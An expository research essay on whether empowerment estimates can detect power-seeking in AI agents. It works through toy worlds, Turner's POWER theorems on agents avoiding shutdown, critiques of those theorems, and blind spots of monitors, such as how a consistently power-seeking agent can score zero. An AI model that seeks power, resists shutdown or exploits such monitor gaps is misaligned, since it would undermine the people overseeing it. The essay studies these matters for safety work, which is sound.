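# Empowerment estimates as detectors of power-seeking in AI agents

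## What empowerment measures and what a detector of power-seeking must show

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over its own future. The agent can be anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot, or a program that browses the web. Empowerment is measured in bits: an agent has zero if its actions make no difference to what happens next, and two if it can reliably bring about any one of four different futures. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for artificial creatures, and much of the later work has built agents that try to increase it.

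A newer proposal applies the measure to agents built for other purposes. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to gather resources and resist shutdown because both help with almost any goal. If empowerment measures influence, a monitor could perhaps compute it from an agent's behaviour and flag the agents or moments that deserve concern. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, suggest this as a preliminary screening for language model agents, but they warn that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent is seeking power. How much that warning matters depends on exactly what empowerment measures.

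### States, actions and bits

The usual model of an agent's world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Most versions add a reward for each state and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the distant future counts. The agent's policy, π(a | s), describes its behaviour as the probability of each action in each state. Song and colleagues let a language-model agent's policy depend on both the model and its prompt, which can include memories and written reasoning. The same model under different instructions is therefore a different policy.

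Entropy measures uncertainty. For a random quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely rooms has 2 bits, and a certainty has 0. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference that the knowledge makes:

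I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that X carries exactly as much information about Y as Y does about X. This symmetry causes most of the problems discussed later.

Information theory uses these quantities to describe communication. A sender picks a signal X, a receiver gets Y, and the channel between them is the table of probabilities p(y | x). How much gets through depends partly on the sender, because someone who transmits the same symbol all day conveys nothing even over a perfect line. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case:

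C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y).

Noise can greatly reduce a channel's capacity. A channel that copies a binary digit perfectly has a capacity of 1 bit, while one that flips the digit a quarter of the time has only about 0.19 bits.

### Empowerment as a channel capacity

In 2005, designers of adaptive systems commonly wrote a fresh utility function for each task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, wanted one that would serve any creature with sensors and limbs. They noticed the same theme in very different places. Othello players do well to keep many moves open, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and money is useful to people who have not yet decided what to buy. Their idea was to treat acting as sending a message to one's own future. The signal is a sequence of n actions, the received message is the agent's sensor reading n steps later, and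 the world in between is the channel. The n-step empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

Eₙ = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ),

where Sₙ is the sensor reading after the nth action. The maximum runs over every way of choosing action sequences in advance, without adjusting them on the way. Conditioning the whole expression on the present state of the world gives an empowerment for each state.

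When every action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) derives this from the general formula. Once the actions are known, no uncertainty about the outcome remains, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). That entropy is largest, and equals the logarithm, when the agent spreads its choices so that all reachable states are equally likely.

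On an infinite open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stand still can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it can also control where the box ends up. If the agent's sensor does not register the box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because their definition counts only the influence that the agent can perceive. Song and colleagues define empowerment over the underlying states instead, which suits an outside monitor better because an agent can change a great deal that it never observes.

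### A fork and a hub

A very small world shows most of what can go wrong. An agent starts at a fork. Turning left takes it to a permanent "off" state. Turning right takes it to a hub with four doors, each leading to a different room that it can't leave.

One-step empowerment here is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach. From "off" it can reach one state, which gives 0 bits. From the fork it can reach two, which gives 1 bit, and from the hub four, which gives 2 bits. Turning right at the fork therefore doubles the agent's empowerment, and turning left reduces it to zero. This matches the intuition that avoiding shutdown and keeping options open are forms of gaining power.

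The match is looser than it appears. Each room is as much of a dead end as "off", so when the agent uses one of the options it gained and enters a room, its empowerment drops from 2 bits to 0. The effect of turning right also depends on the horizon. In two steps, the agent at the fork can reach five final states ("off" and the four rooms), so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, while at the hub it can still reach only the four rooms and has 2 bits. Turning right therefore lowers two-step empowerment by about a third of a bit. On either horizon, though, turning right leaves the agent with 2 bits more than turning left would, which is a good reason to compare an action with its alternatives rather than with the agent's previous position.

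Now suppose the doors are faulty, and a random one opens whatever the agent does. Over many runs the agent still ends up in all four rooms equally often, so the entropy of the outcome is still 2 bits. But knowing the action removes none of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) describes a similar two-state world, where every action leads to either state with probability one half and no strategy does better than any other. Partial faults give values in between. If the door the agent chooses opens half the time, and otherwise one of the other three opens at random, the hub's empowerment is about 0.21 bits. A monitor that only counted the rooms an agent visited would score the working and broken hubs the same.

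### Having influence and using it

Potential empowerment, the capacity of the channel from actions to future states, measures what an agent *could* do. It is defined as a maximum over action distributions, so it does not depend on the agent's policy. A reckless agent and a timid one at the same hub both have 2 bits. Capdepuy distinguishes this potential flow of information from the actual flow, the amount an agent sends with the controller it has.

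*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "being in control" and "actively exerting control", using the example of a hiker on a mountain. Under one policy, the hiker climbs to the peak, from which many trails lead down, and stays there. Under another, the hiker starts at the peak and takes different trails down on different occasions. Both policies relate to control, but only the second produces observed behaviour that shows the peak gives access to many places.

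Effective empowerment is the mutual information that an agent's actual policy produces. In the version that Song and colleagues use, the future state S₊ lies a random number of steps ahead: k steps with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, which for γ = 0.9 averages nine steps. The agent follows its usual policy in the meantime. The score is an average over the states s that the agent visits:

E(π) = average over s of I(A; S₊ | s).

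Ji and colleagues compute effective empowerment over skills instead of single actions. A skill is a way of behaving, such as "go to the left side of the room". The agent selects it at the start, but it can include reactions to events along the way. Computing empowerment over skills and over single actions can give different numbers for the same agent, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

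State-action empowerment breaks the average down further, into a score for one action in one state:

E(s, a) = Σ P(s₊ | s, a) log₂ [ P(s₊ | s, a) / P(s₊ | s) ],

with the sum running over future states s₊. The numerator describes the futures that follow this action, and the denominator the futures that the policy produces from this state on average. An action scores high when its consequences stand out from the usual run of things. Weighting each action's score by its probability under the policy gives back the effective empowerment of the state.

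### The ceiling set by the agent's own variability

Here the symmetry of mutual information begins to bite. Written from the side of the action,

I(A; S₊ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S₊, s) ≤ H(A | s),

because the entropy that the middle expression subtracts cannot be negative. In words, the effective empowerment of a state can never exceed the entropy of the agent's choice of action there. An agent that always does the same thing in a given state scores exactly zero at that state, whatever the action achieves. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and always right in another. Its actions and its location are closely linked, and yet its influence by this measure is close to zero.

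At the fork the result is perverse. The table takes the next state as the future and gives all scores in bits.

| Probability of turning right | Effective empowerment at the fork | Score for turning right | Score for turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | never taken |

An agent that always turns right, and so avoids the "off" state, scores zero, the same as an agent that always switches itself off. The score is highest when the agent is equally likely to go left or right, and it falls as the agent escapes "off" more reliably than that. The single-step scores are no better. Left and right lead to futures that never overlap, so an action's score depends only on how rare the action is. The alarming score in the table (6.64 bits) is for the rare case in which the agent lets itself be shut down.

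The agent's behavior can also vary later, after it has gained power. Suppose an operator randomly assigns the agent one of the four rooms in each run. The agent always turns right, so it scores 0 at the fork, but its choice of door varies between runs, so it scores 2 bits at the hub. Effective empowerment then detects the use of power but not its acquisition. If the monitor records the assigned room as part of the state, the agent's choice of door is fully predictable in every state, and the score at the hub also falls to 0.

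The ceiling does not apply to potential empowerment, because its definition replaces the agent's own choices with the best possible ones. For the same reason, potential empowerment contains no information about the agent's conduct. Evidence about conduct has to come from which states the agent moves to.

### What a detector has to separate

A detector is a score with a threshold, and its quality depends on how often it flags real cases and how often it raises false alarms. It is not enough for the score to tend to be higher for power-seeking agents, because when real cases are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose that one run in a thousand involves worrying power-seeking, and that a detector catches 90% of those runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Only about one flag in 57 is then correct.

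The word "power-seeking" also covers several situations that a detector should distinguish. If an operator starts the agent at the hub, the agent has 2 bits of potential empowerment without having done anything to get them. The high reading describes the agent's position and is not evidence of its inclinations.

Or the operator might start the agent at the fork and tell it to fetch something from the third room. The only route runs through the hub, so the agent has to gain power to do as it was told. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls an action power-seeking when it leads to states of higher power than the alternatives would. It measures a state's power by the average value an optimal agent could get from that state over many possible reward functions. By this definition, turning right is still a power-seeking action. The definition is sensible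 for proving theorems about actions, but it is too broad for an alarm because nearly every useful agent would set it off.

If the agent is instead told to turn left and switch itself off, but turns right, it makes the same move and passes through the same states as in the fetching task. Any score computed from states and actions alone must therefore be the same for both runs. The runs differ only in what the task required, so a detector of *excess* power needs information about the task. Excess also comes in degrees. If the fork had an extra exit leading straight to the third room, fetching would no longer require the hub, and an agent that went through the hub anyway would have gained three options it did not need.

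A tendency has to show up across situations, so one run with clear excess isn't enough. The agent may have misread the instruction, or it may have a habit of turning right. In the small world, swapping the two sides of the fork separates a preference for the hub from a preference for the right. Replacing the working doors with the faulty ones is a more informative test, because the hub then offers the same variety of outcomes but gives the agent no control over them. An agent that heads for the hub regardless may simply be avoiding "off". Heading there only when the doors work is much better evidence that the agent seeks control.

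### Three candidate scores

The most direct score is the rise in potential empowerment along the agent's path minus the rise along a baseline policy's path. The natural baseline is a policy that completes the assigned task while gaining as little power as possible. In the fetching task, the baseline also turns right, so the difference is zero. In the switching-off task, the agent goes from 1 bit to 2 and the baseline goes from 1 bit to 0, so the difference is 2 bits. With the two-step figures, empowerment falls under both policies, but the difference is still 2 bits. No other score considered here can distinguish necessary power from excess power, even in principle.

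It is hard to apply, though, because someone has to specify the baseline, which in a realistic setting means deciding how much access a task needs. Computing the capacities also requires transition probabilities for actions that the agent never took. Timing matters too, because once the agent has entered a room, both sides of the comparison are 0 bits. Finally, the measure does not depend on what the options are, so four broom cupboards count as much as four bank vaults. Klyubin and colleagues present this independence from the "meaning" of actions or states as an advantage.

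A policy's effective empowerment is far easier to obtain because it needs only recorded behaviour and an estimator (a procedure for approximating mutual information from samples), not a baseline or a search for the best possible actions. Song and colleagues propose it mainly as an indicator of general capability, which suits it better than detecting power-seeking. The action-entropy ceiling would keep the estimate low in the states where a determined power-seeker acts most consistently. The estimate could pick up the varied ways an agent uses power after gaining it, but a capable agent doing its assigned job would produce the same signal.

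The state-action score of single steps is useful in practice because it identifies a specific moment that a person can inspect. It should work best where an agent sometimes gains access and sometimes fails, because the successful step then leads to futures that differ visibly from the average, and worst on routine power-gaining, as the table shows. It can also miss influence that several actions exert together. Belikov describes a world in which an agent makes two binary choices and then observes a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. The earlier observations don't record the first choice. If both choices are coin tosses, an onlooker can't predict the outcome from either one alone. The two together determine it, so the pair carries 1 bit while each step scores 0. Scoring whole sequences recovers the missing bit, but the number of sequences doubles with each further binary choice.

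## Theory: what the power-seeking theorems prove, and how their measure differs from empowerment

Empowerment does not depend on an agent's goals. Turner and colleagues measure power by averaging over many possible goals, and their theorems concern how many of those goals make it optimal to move towards states with high power.

### Power as average success

The measure follows a view with some standing in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal here is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. V*(s, γ) is the discounted total reward that the best policy for R collects when it starts from state s. POWER is then

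POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the discounted total into something like a reward per step. Otherwise, the value would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

In the fork and hub, let each state's reward be drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in "off" collects the same reward forever, so the POWER of "off" is 1/2, the mean of a single draw. An agent at the hub picks the best of four rooms and stays there. The highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so the hub's POWER is 4/5. The discount factor cancels out of both results.

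POWER at the fork itself depends on the discount rate. For a very far-sighted agent it is 5/6, the expected value of the best of five final states, so turning right slightly lowers POWER. For a very short-sighted agent it is only 2/3, so turning right raises POWER. Two-step and one-step empowerment disagreed in the same way. At every discount rate, though, turning right leads to more POWER than turning left (4/5 instead of 1/2).

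| State | One-step empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| "Off" | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hub where a random door opens | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hub where the chosen door opens half the time | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Hub with four working doors | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Hub with 1,000 working doors | 9.97 | 0.999 |

Empowerment and POWER rank these states in the same order, and the broken hub's variety raises neither. But the gaps between the states are very different on the two measures. A hub whose doors work half the time has a tenth of the working hub's empowerment but a third of its advantage in POWER. Going from four doors to 1,000 adds almost 8 bits of empowerment but less than 0.2 to POWER, because the best of four rooms is usually good already. Converting either measure into the other requires further assumptions about goals.

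### Why most reward functions favour the hub

POWER depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. If the only goal in the distribution is to be in "off", then "off" has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a result that did not depend on one favoured distribution. They consider every way of reshuffling a reward function's values among the states. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many reshufflings support the claim as contradict it.

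For a far-sighted agent at the fork, only where it ends up matters. If its reward function makes turning left strictly best, "off" must have a higher reward than any of the rooms. Swapping the rewards of "off" and the first room makes that room the best place to end up, so the agent turns right. The swap never turns two different left-turning reward functions into the same function, so at least as many reward functions favour turning right as favour turning left.

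The general theorem replaces "off" and the rooms with sets of options. An option records the discounted number of times the agent would visit each state under some policy. If the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after another, and the agent cannot reach the same states by some third route, most reward functions favour the first action. This holds at every discount rate, but the copy must match exactly, including in timing. The fork does not meet this requirement because an agent that turns right spends a step in the hub before it reaches a room. A separate theorem covers the far-sighted case, where states the agent only passes through do not count.

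When rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the probability that turning right is optimal at the fork is 0.5 + 0.3γ. This probability is 50% for an agent that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) and 77% when γ is 0.9, and it approaches 80% as the agent becomes more far-sighted (γ approaches 1).

Many models represent shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave, so the far-sighted theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown when the agent could settle in other states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost can end up in one "game over" state or go on to thousands of other configurations. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions over those configurations make it optimal to stay alive, including functions unrelated to the game's real score. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents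 would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### The case against empowerment

An appendix to the same paper argues that POWER is the better measure of control. One objection to n-step empowerment is that it depends on a choice of horizon, which nothing in the agent's situation determines. For example, an agent might start in a corridor with a room on either side and have to move at every step. After an odd number of steps it can be in either room, and after an even number it is always back in the corridor. Its empowerment therefore alternates between 1 bit and 0 bits however long the horizon gets, so it has no long-run value. POWER settles at 7/12 under uniformly distributed rewards, because the agent spends half its time in the better room and half in the corridor.

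This objection is fair for a fixed horizon but weaker against the version of effective empowerment that Song and colleagues use, because its random horizon mixes odd and even steps. The score for a fixed policy in a finite world then approaches a limit as γ approaches 1, but someone still has to choose γ.

The other complaint is harder to answer. Suppose an agent first enters one of two black rooms and then one of two red rooms, where it stays. In one building each black room leads to a different red room, and in another each black room leads to both. Empowerment is 1 bit at the entrance of either building, whatever the horizon, because the agent can always reach exactly two rooms. But the agent in the second building can choose the better black room and then the better red room, while in the first its choice of black room determines the red room. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is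 about 0.62 at the first entrance and 0.67 at the second.

Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by measuring the capacity from the agent's actions to the whole trajectory of states instead of to the final state. They would let the agent choose among stationary policies, which always respond to a given state in the same way. The first building then offers two trajectories (1 bit) and the second offers four (2 bits). The corridor scores 1 bit at any horizon, since there are two rooms to keep returning to. Turner and colleagues still prefer POWER for MDPs because it is built on optimal value.

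The repair has a drawback for monitoring, because it counts two routes to the same place as different futures. A robot in an empty warehouse would score high because it could cross the floor in many ways. Neither the repair nor a switch to POWER shows what the agent actually does, since both still measure only what it could do.

### Power that is not worth seeking, or not within reach

Optimal agents do not always tend to seek POWER, even though POWER is average optimal value. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go north to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or north-east to one with a POWER of 2/3. In the long run, the northern state gives access to three places to settle, and the north-eastern state to two of the same three. Going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, those under which the extra place is the best one, and is a detour for the rest. POWER averages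 how much an agent could gain, while the frequency with which an action is optimal depends only on which action is better, not by how much.

A second difficulty is that an agent may be unable to use the power it is measured as having. Some sequence of choices would lead you to the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent with an astronomically large number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one outcome, one to a second, and all the others to a third. The right side has the higher POWER (3/4 against 2/3 with uniform rewards). But an agent that learns by trial and error will practically never find the two special actions, so for that agent the right side is worth 1/2 and the left side still 2/3. Potential empowerment has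 the same flaw, because it is log₂ 3 bits on the right and 1 bit on the left.

The proposed fix, bounded POWER, replaces the best possible policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows, so an agent can gain power by learning. At the start, the agent acts at random whatever its goal, and its bounded POWER is 1/2. The value rises to 3/4 once the agent can reach three of the five outcomes, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five.

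Bounded POWER is the nearest counterpart to effective empowerment, since both depend on the actual agent. But they need different evidence, because bounded POWER depends on what the agent would do under each of many goals, which recordings of one policy don't show. Considering many goals removes the problem with predictable agents, because an agent that always turns right on its present task may still turn left on another. However, someone has to give the agent those other tasks and watch what it does, or predict the results. This is easier for a language-model agent, which takes its task from a prompt, than for a robot trained on a single reward.

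### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal, since trained agents rarely are. It models decision-making as any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. Its result depends on whether changing the setting can redirect the procedure. Suppose that for every setting under which the agent prefers outcomes in a set A, there are n rearrangements of that setting under which it prefers outcomes in a set B, with no rearranged setting counted twice. Then settings that favour B outnumber settings that favour A by at least n to one.

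At the fork, the reward of "off" can be swapped with that of any of four rooms, so n is 4 and the theorem recovers the figure of 4/5. The earlier argument gave a lower bound of only 1/2. Similarly, in a simplified Pac-Man with three endings (the ghost, a cherry and an apple), there are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the endings. The ghost is best in two of them, and an ending in which Pac-Man survives is best in the other four.

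Power-seeking tendencies depend on how competent an agent is, and not much on whether it is optimal. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so rewards in later rooms can't affect what it learns, and no reward function can redirect it to those rooms. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms may stay for a key if the key is worth more than a sword, but leaves to get the sword if the sword is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally easier to redirect, and so produce stronger tendencies to gain power. If they are right, competence and power-gaining moves should increase together, which makes it harder for a monitor to tell them apart.

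All of these results count settings as if every rearrangement were equally plausible. Training makes some more plausible than others, because developers reward the behaviour they want. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) restricts the count to goals that training could have produced. It defines a training-compatible goal as a reward function under which everything the trained agent does in its training situations is optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin always sat at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's training behaviour. The two goals require different behaviour only when someone moves the coin.

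The agent then arrives in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and none of the states it can reach from there occurred in training. Swapping rewards between those states therefore doesn't affect the training record. If a training-compatible goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting produces another training-compatible goal that favours carrying on. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals avoid shutdown.

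Krakovna and Kramar plainly state the proof's many assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and the new situation is completely cut off from the old ones. In their setting the agent collects the reward for shutdown once, whereas in the fork example above it collects the reward for "off" at every step. This modelling choice matters more than it seems to. For the same agent, with γ = 0.9 and uniform rewards, "off" is the best choice for 23% of reward functions if its reward repeats forever, but for only about one in 200,000 if the agent collects it once.

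### How much the count predicts

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems of this kind do not support the fears based on them. Part of the objection is about how strongly agents want power. Money would help with many of your goals, but it does not follow that you would rob a bank, because you also care about other things. Fears of catastrophe require agents that want power badly enough to disempower humanity, and a theorem about avoiding shutdown does not come close to showing that they would.

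The stronger objections are to how the theorems count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can only do things like count sheep. It can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions should now favour going there. If the fork's "off" became a Dreamland of nine states, a far-sighted agent with random rewards would choose it nine times out of 13. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents confine themselves to harmless states. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see the nine states as much the same, counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. Empowerment has the same weakness, since nine connected states offer log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits and the hub only 2.

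Thorstad also calls reshuffled goals "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own values, so we can infer little about what it will do from the fact that most rearrangements of those values would lead to different behaviour. Somebody who helps an old lady across the street was not close to robbing her just because swapping some of their values would have led them to do so. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged goals.

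The restriction to training-compatible goals is the best reply to this last point. It excludes goals that conflict with anything the agent did in training, so the remaining goals are not far-fetched in the way that robbing the old lady is. But it does not show that training is equally likely to produce each of them. Capable systems trained on broad data may carry their values into new situations, as Thorstad expects, and they also face fewer situations that are wholly new. The reply is therefore most convincing for narrow agents such as the CoinRun player. It does not address the Dreamland problem, which comes from how the modeller divides the world into states.

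Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea but finds a different limit. Tarsney models choices as a decision tree in which each position gives the agent a set of lotteries over final outcomes. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose it, and may give something up to reach it. This condition seldom holds in real choices, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

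Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions, and therefore no single number, can predict in every case which position random agents tend to prefer. In an example with five outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, and chance then picks evenly among the other four. A second position lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/7, while the others have 1/7 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it can avoid that outcome for certain instead of with probability 6/7. An agent that only wants to reach one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 3/7 instead of 1/4.

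Empowerment and POWER both rank every position, so the result applies to both, but they rank these two positions in opposite orders. Empowerment is higher in the first position (0.32 bits, compared with 0.19 in the second), while POWER with uniform rewards is higher in the second (0.595, compared with 0.583 in the first). Both describe the environment correctly, but they weight kinds of control differently, and which kind an agent will want depends on its goals.

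Not knowing an agent's goals matters least when the agent could gain extreme power. Tarsney points out that an agent able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is in an excellent position for almost any goal, so most expected-utility maximisers would be tempted to seek such power unless they had to give up a lot to get it or their situation was already very good. The prediction is much weaker in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for anything close to that much power. I don't read this as a rebuttal of Thorstad, whose main question is where goals come from.

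### Does an ideal agent maximise empowerment?

In the theorems so far, power is a means to reward. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) claims more directly that an ideally intelligent agent maximises empowerment itself. If that were true, a high empowerment estimate would be a natural sign of advanced AI.

Their ideal agent is AIXI, a mathematical model that considers every computable environment, weighs each by the evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define a variant called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of searching through all possible plans. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term for the mismatch between the optimal policy π* and the agent's prediction of itself, ζ. They then derive

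variational empowerment = mutual information − mismatch between π* and ζ.

Variational empowerment estimates mutual information between actions and futures using a learned guess about which actions led to a given future. The estimate falls below the true value by the mismatch between this guess and the actual probabilities of those actions. This mismatch is never negative, so the estimate never exceeds the true value. According to one argument, the mismatch shrinks to zero as Self-AIXI learns, and variational empowerment reaches its maximum.

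The conclusion does not follow. The mismatch is the gap between the estimate and the quantity it estimates, so closing it makes the estimate accurate but gives the agent no more influence. Suppose AIXI has learned that "off" gives the most reward. It turns left at the fork every time, Self-AIXI learns to predict this perfectly, and the mismatch is zero. The argument would count this as maximising variational empowerment, but the mutual information is also 0 bits because the agent never varies its action, and its next state offers no options.

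The derivation has other weak points. It equates the probability of an action given the future that followed with the probability the policy gave that action beforehand. This leaves out the information the future gives about the action, which is what empowerment measures. The mismatch term also has zero weight in the original Self-AIXI.

Even the convergence of Self-AIXI to AIXI is in doubt. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, criticise the original proof for its ad hoc assumptions and prove a near-optimality result without them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a counterexample in which Self-AIXI does not converge to AIXI for a particular environment and prior. An AIXI-like agent may well gain power as a means to reward, for the reasons Turner and colleagues give, but this argument adds no reason to expect it to value empowerment for its own sake.

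### A prior, not a test

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the theorems as good evidence about optimal policies and about learned goals under stated assumptions, but it repeats Turner's caution that trained policies need not optimise reward. Even if every assumption holds, the more goals favour a power-gaining move, the less a monitor can learn from that move about the agent that makes it.

Suppose one agent in 1,000 seeks control whatever its task, and always turns right at the fork. The others are far-sighted and have random goals, so 80% of them turn right too. Seeing an agent turn right raises the probability that it is a control-seeker from one in 1,000 to about one in 800. With 1,000 rooms behind the hub instead of four, nearly all the ordinary agents would turn right, so seeing a right turn would barely change the probability.

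If every agent's task is instead to switch itself off, and ordinary agents turn right by mistake 1% of the time, a right turn raises the probability to about one in 11. The theorems help in choosing this test because they identify shutdown as a point where the assigned task conflicts with most goals. The evidence comes from knowing the task and how often ordinary agents fail at it, and neither POWER nor empowerment provides that information.

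## Theory: when high empowerment implies an ability to achieve goals

Unlike POWER, which averages over goals, empowerment doesn't take goals into account. Researchers have still long hoped that it would help with many tasks, since an agent with many ways to steer its future can presumably steer it somewhere useful. Two papers from late 2026 examine this idea mathematically. One proves that empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to new rewards, provided the rewards favour no state in advance. The other proves that an agent that can attain many different goals must have some empowerment, but that an agent with a lot of empowerment may be unable to attain any of them.

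### Empowerment as a radius

Suppose an observer expects futures with probabilities q, but they occur with probabilities p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far off the observer is:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [ p(s) / q(s) ].

The KL divergence is zero when p and q agree, and infinite if something happens that the observer thought impossible. If the observer considers the hub's four rooms equally likely but the agent always takes the third door, the divergence is log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits. State-action empowerment is also a KL divergence.

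Ji and colleagues prove that the potential empowerment of a state is the radius of the set of futures an agent can reach from it. Every policy the agent could follow gives a distribution over future states. Now choose a single forecast q that makes the largest divergence from any of these distributions as small as possible. That divergence is the potential empowerment:

E(s) = min over q of [ max over reachable p of D(p ‖ q) ].

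At the working hub, the best forecast gives each room a probability of one quarter, and each door's future is 2 bits from that forecast. At the broken hub, every door gives the same distribution, so a forecast can match it exactly and the radius is zero. When the chosen door opens half the time, each door's future is 0.21 bits from the best forecast.

Empowerment also measures time saved. An agent that picks a random door on each attempt needs four attempts on average to reach the third room, while an agent that commits to the right door needs one. The logarithm of this ratio is again 2 bits. In finite worlds, potential empowerment is the largest average saving of this kind that any repertoire of skills can achieve. This helps explain why doorways score highly. Ji and colleagues put a wall with a gap in an eight-by-eight grid and found that, over a long horizon, empowerment was highest around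 the gap, where the choice of direction most affects what the agent can reach quickly.

The geometry extends earlier work on agents that learn skills without a reward. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the most informative set of skills gives the best starting point for the worst possible reward function, when the agent is penalised for departing from that starting point. They also showed that these skills can leave out behaviour that is optimal for some rewards, however many skills the agent learns.

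This gap means that a monitor can miss a large gain in ability. Suppose one door leads to room A 90% of the time, another leads to room B 90% of the time, and both otherwise lead to room C. The agent's empowerment is 0.9 bits. It then gains a third door, which leads to C 50% of the time and to A and B 25% of the time each. Its best chance of reaching C rises from 10% to 50%, but its empowerment stays at exactly 0.9 bits. The new door's future is only 0.74 bits from the centre, so it doesn't enlarge the radius.

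### A guaranteed minimum of adaptability

Ji and colleagues' guarantee concerns an agent that has a repertoire of skills and then learns what its reward is. The agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Its adaptability J is the average of that best result over many possible reward functions. Each state's reward comes independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution, such as an equal probability for every state. The bound is

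J ≥ I(Z; S₊) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where Z is the skill and the information is in natural units. This guarantees about 0.34 units of reward per bit. If the repertoire is the most informative one possible, the information equals the state's potential empowerment.

If we count only the four rooms, the bound guarantees an average reward of at least 0.69 at the hub. The actual average is 2.06, so the bound is correct but loose. In Ji and colleagues' own small examples, the bound tightens as the agent's control becomes more reliable and loosens as the number of outcomes grows.

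The proof first shows that J must be large if the skills' futures are far from their average. For any reward function, the best skill does at least as well as any particular skill and at least as well as a skill picked at random. Being able to choose between the two is worth more when their futures differ more. The proof then shows that the futures can't carry much information about the skill unless they are far from their average.

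With this choice of variance, a modeller can split every state in two without changing the distribution of total reward, as long as each skill divides its visits evenly between the halves. But if the agent can choose between the halves, the split gives it new options, and the bound treats them as potentially valuable.

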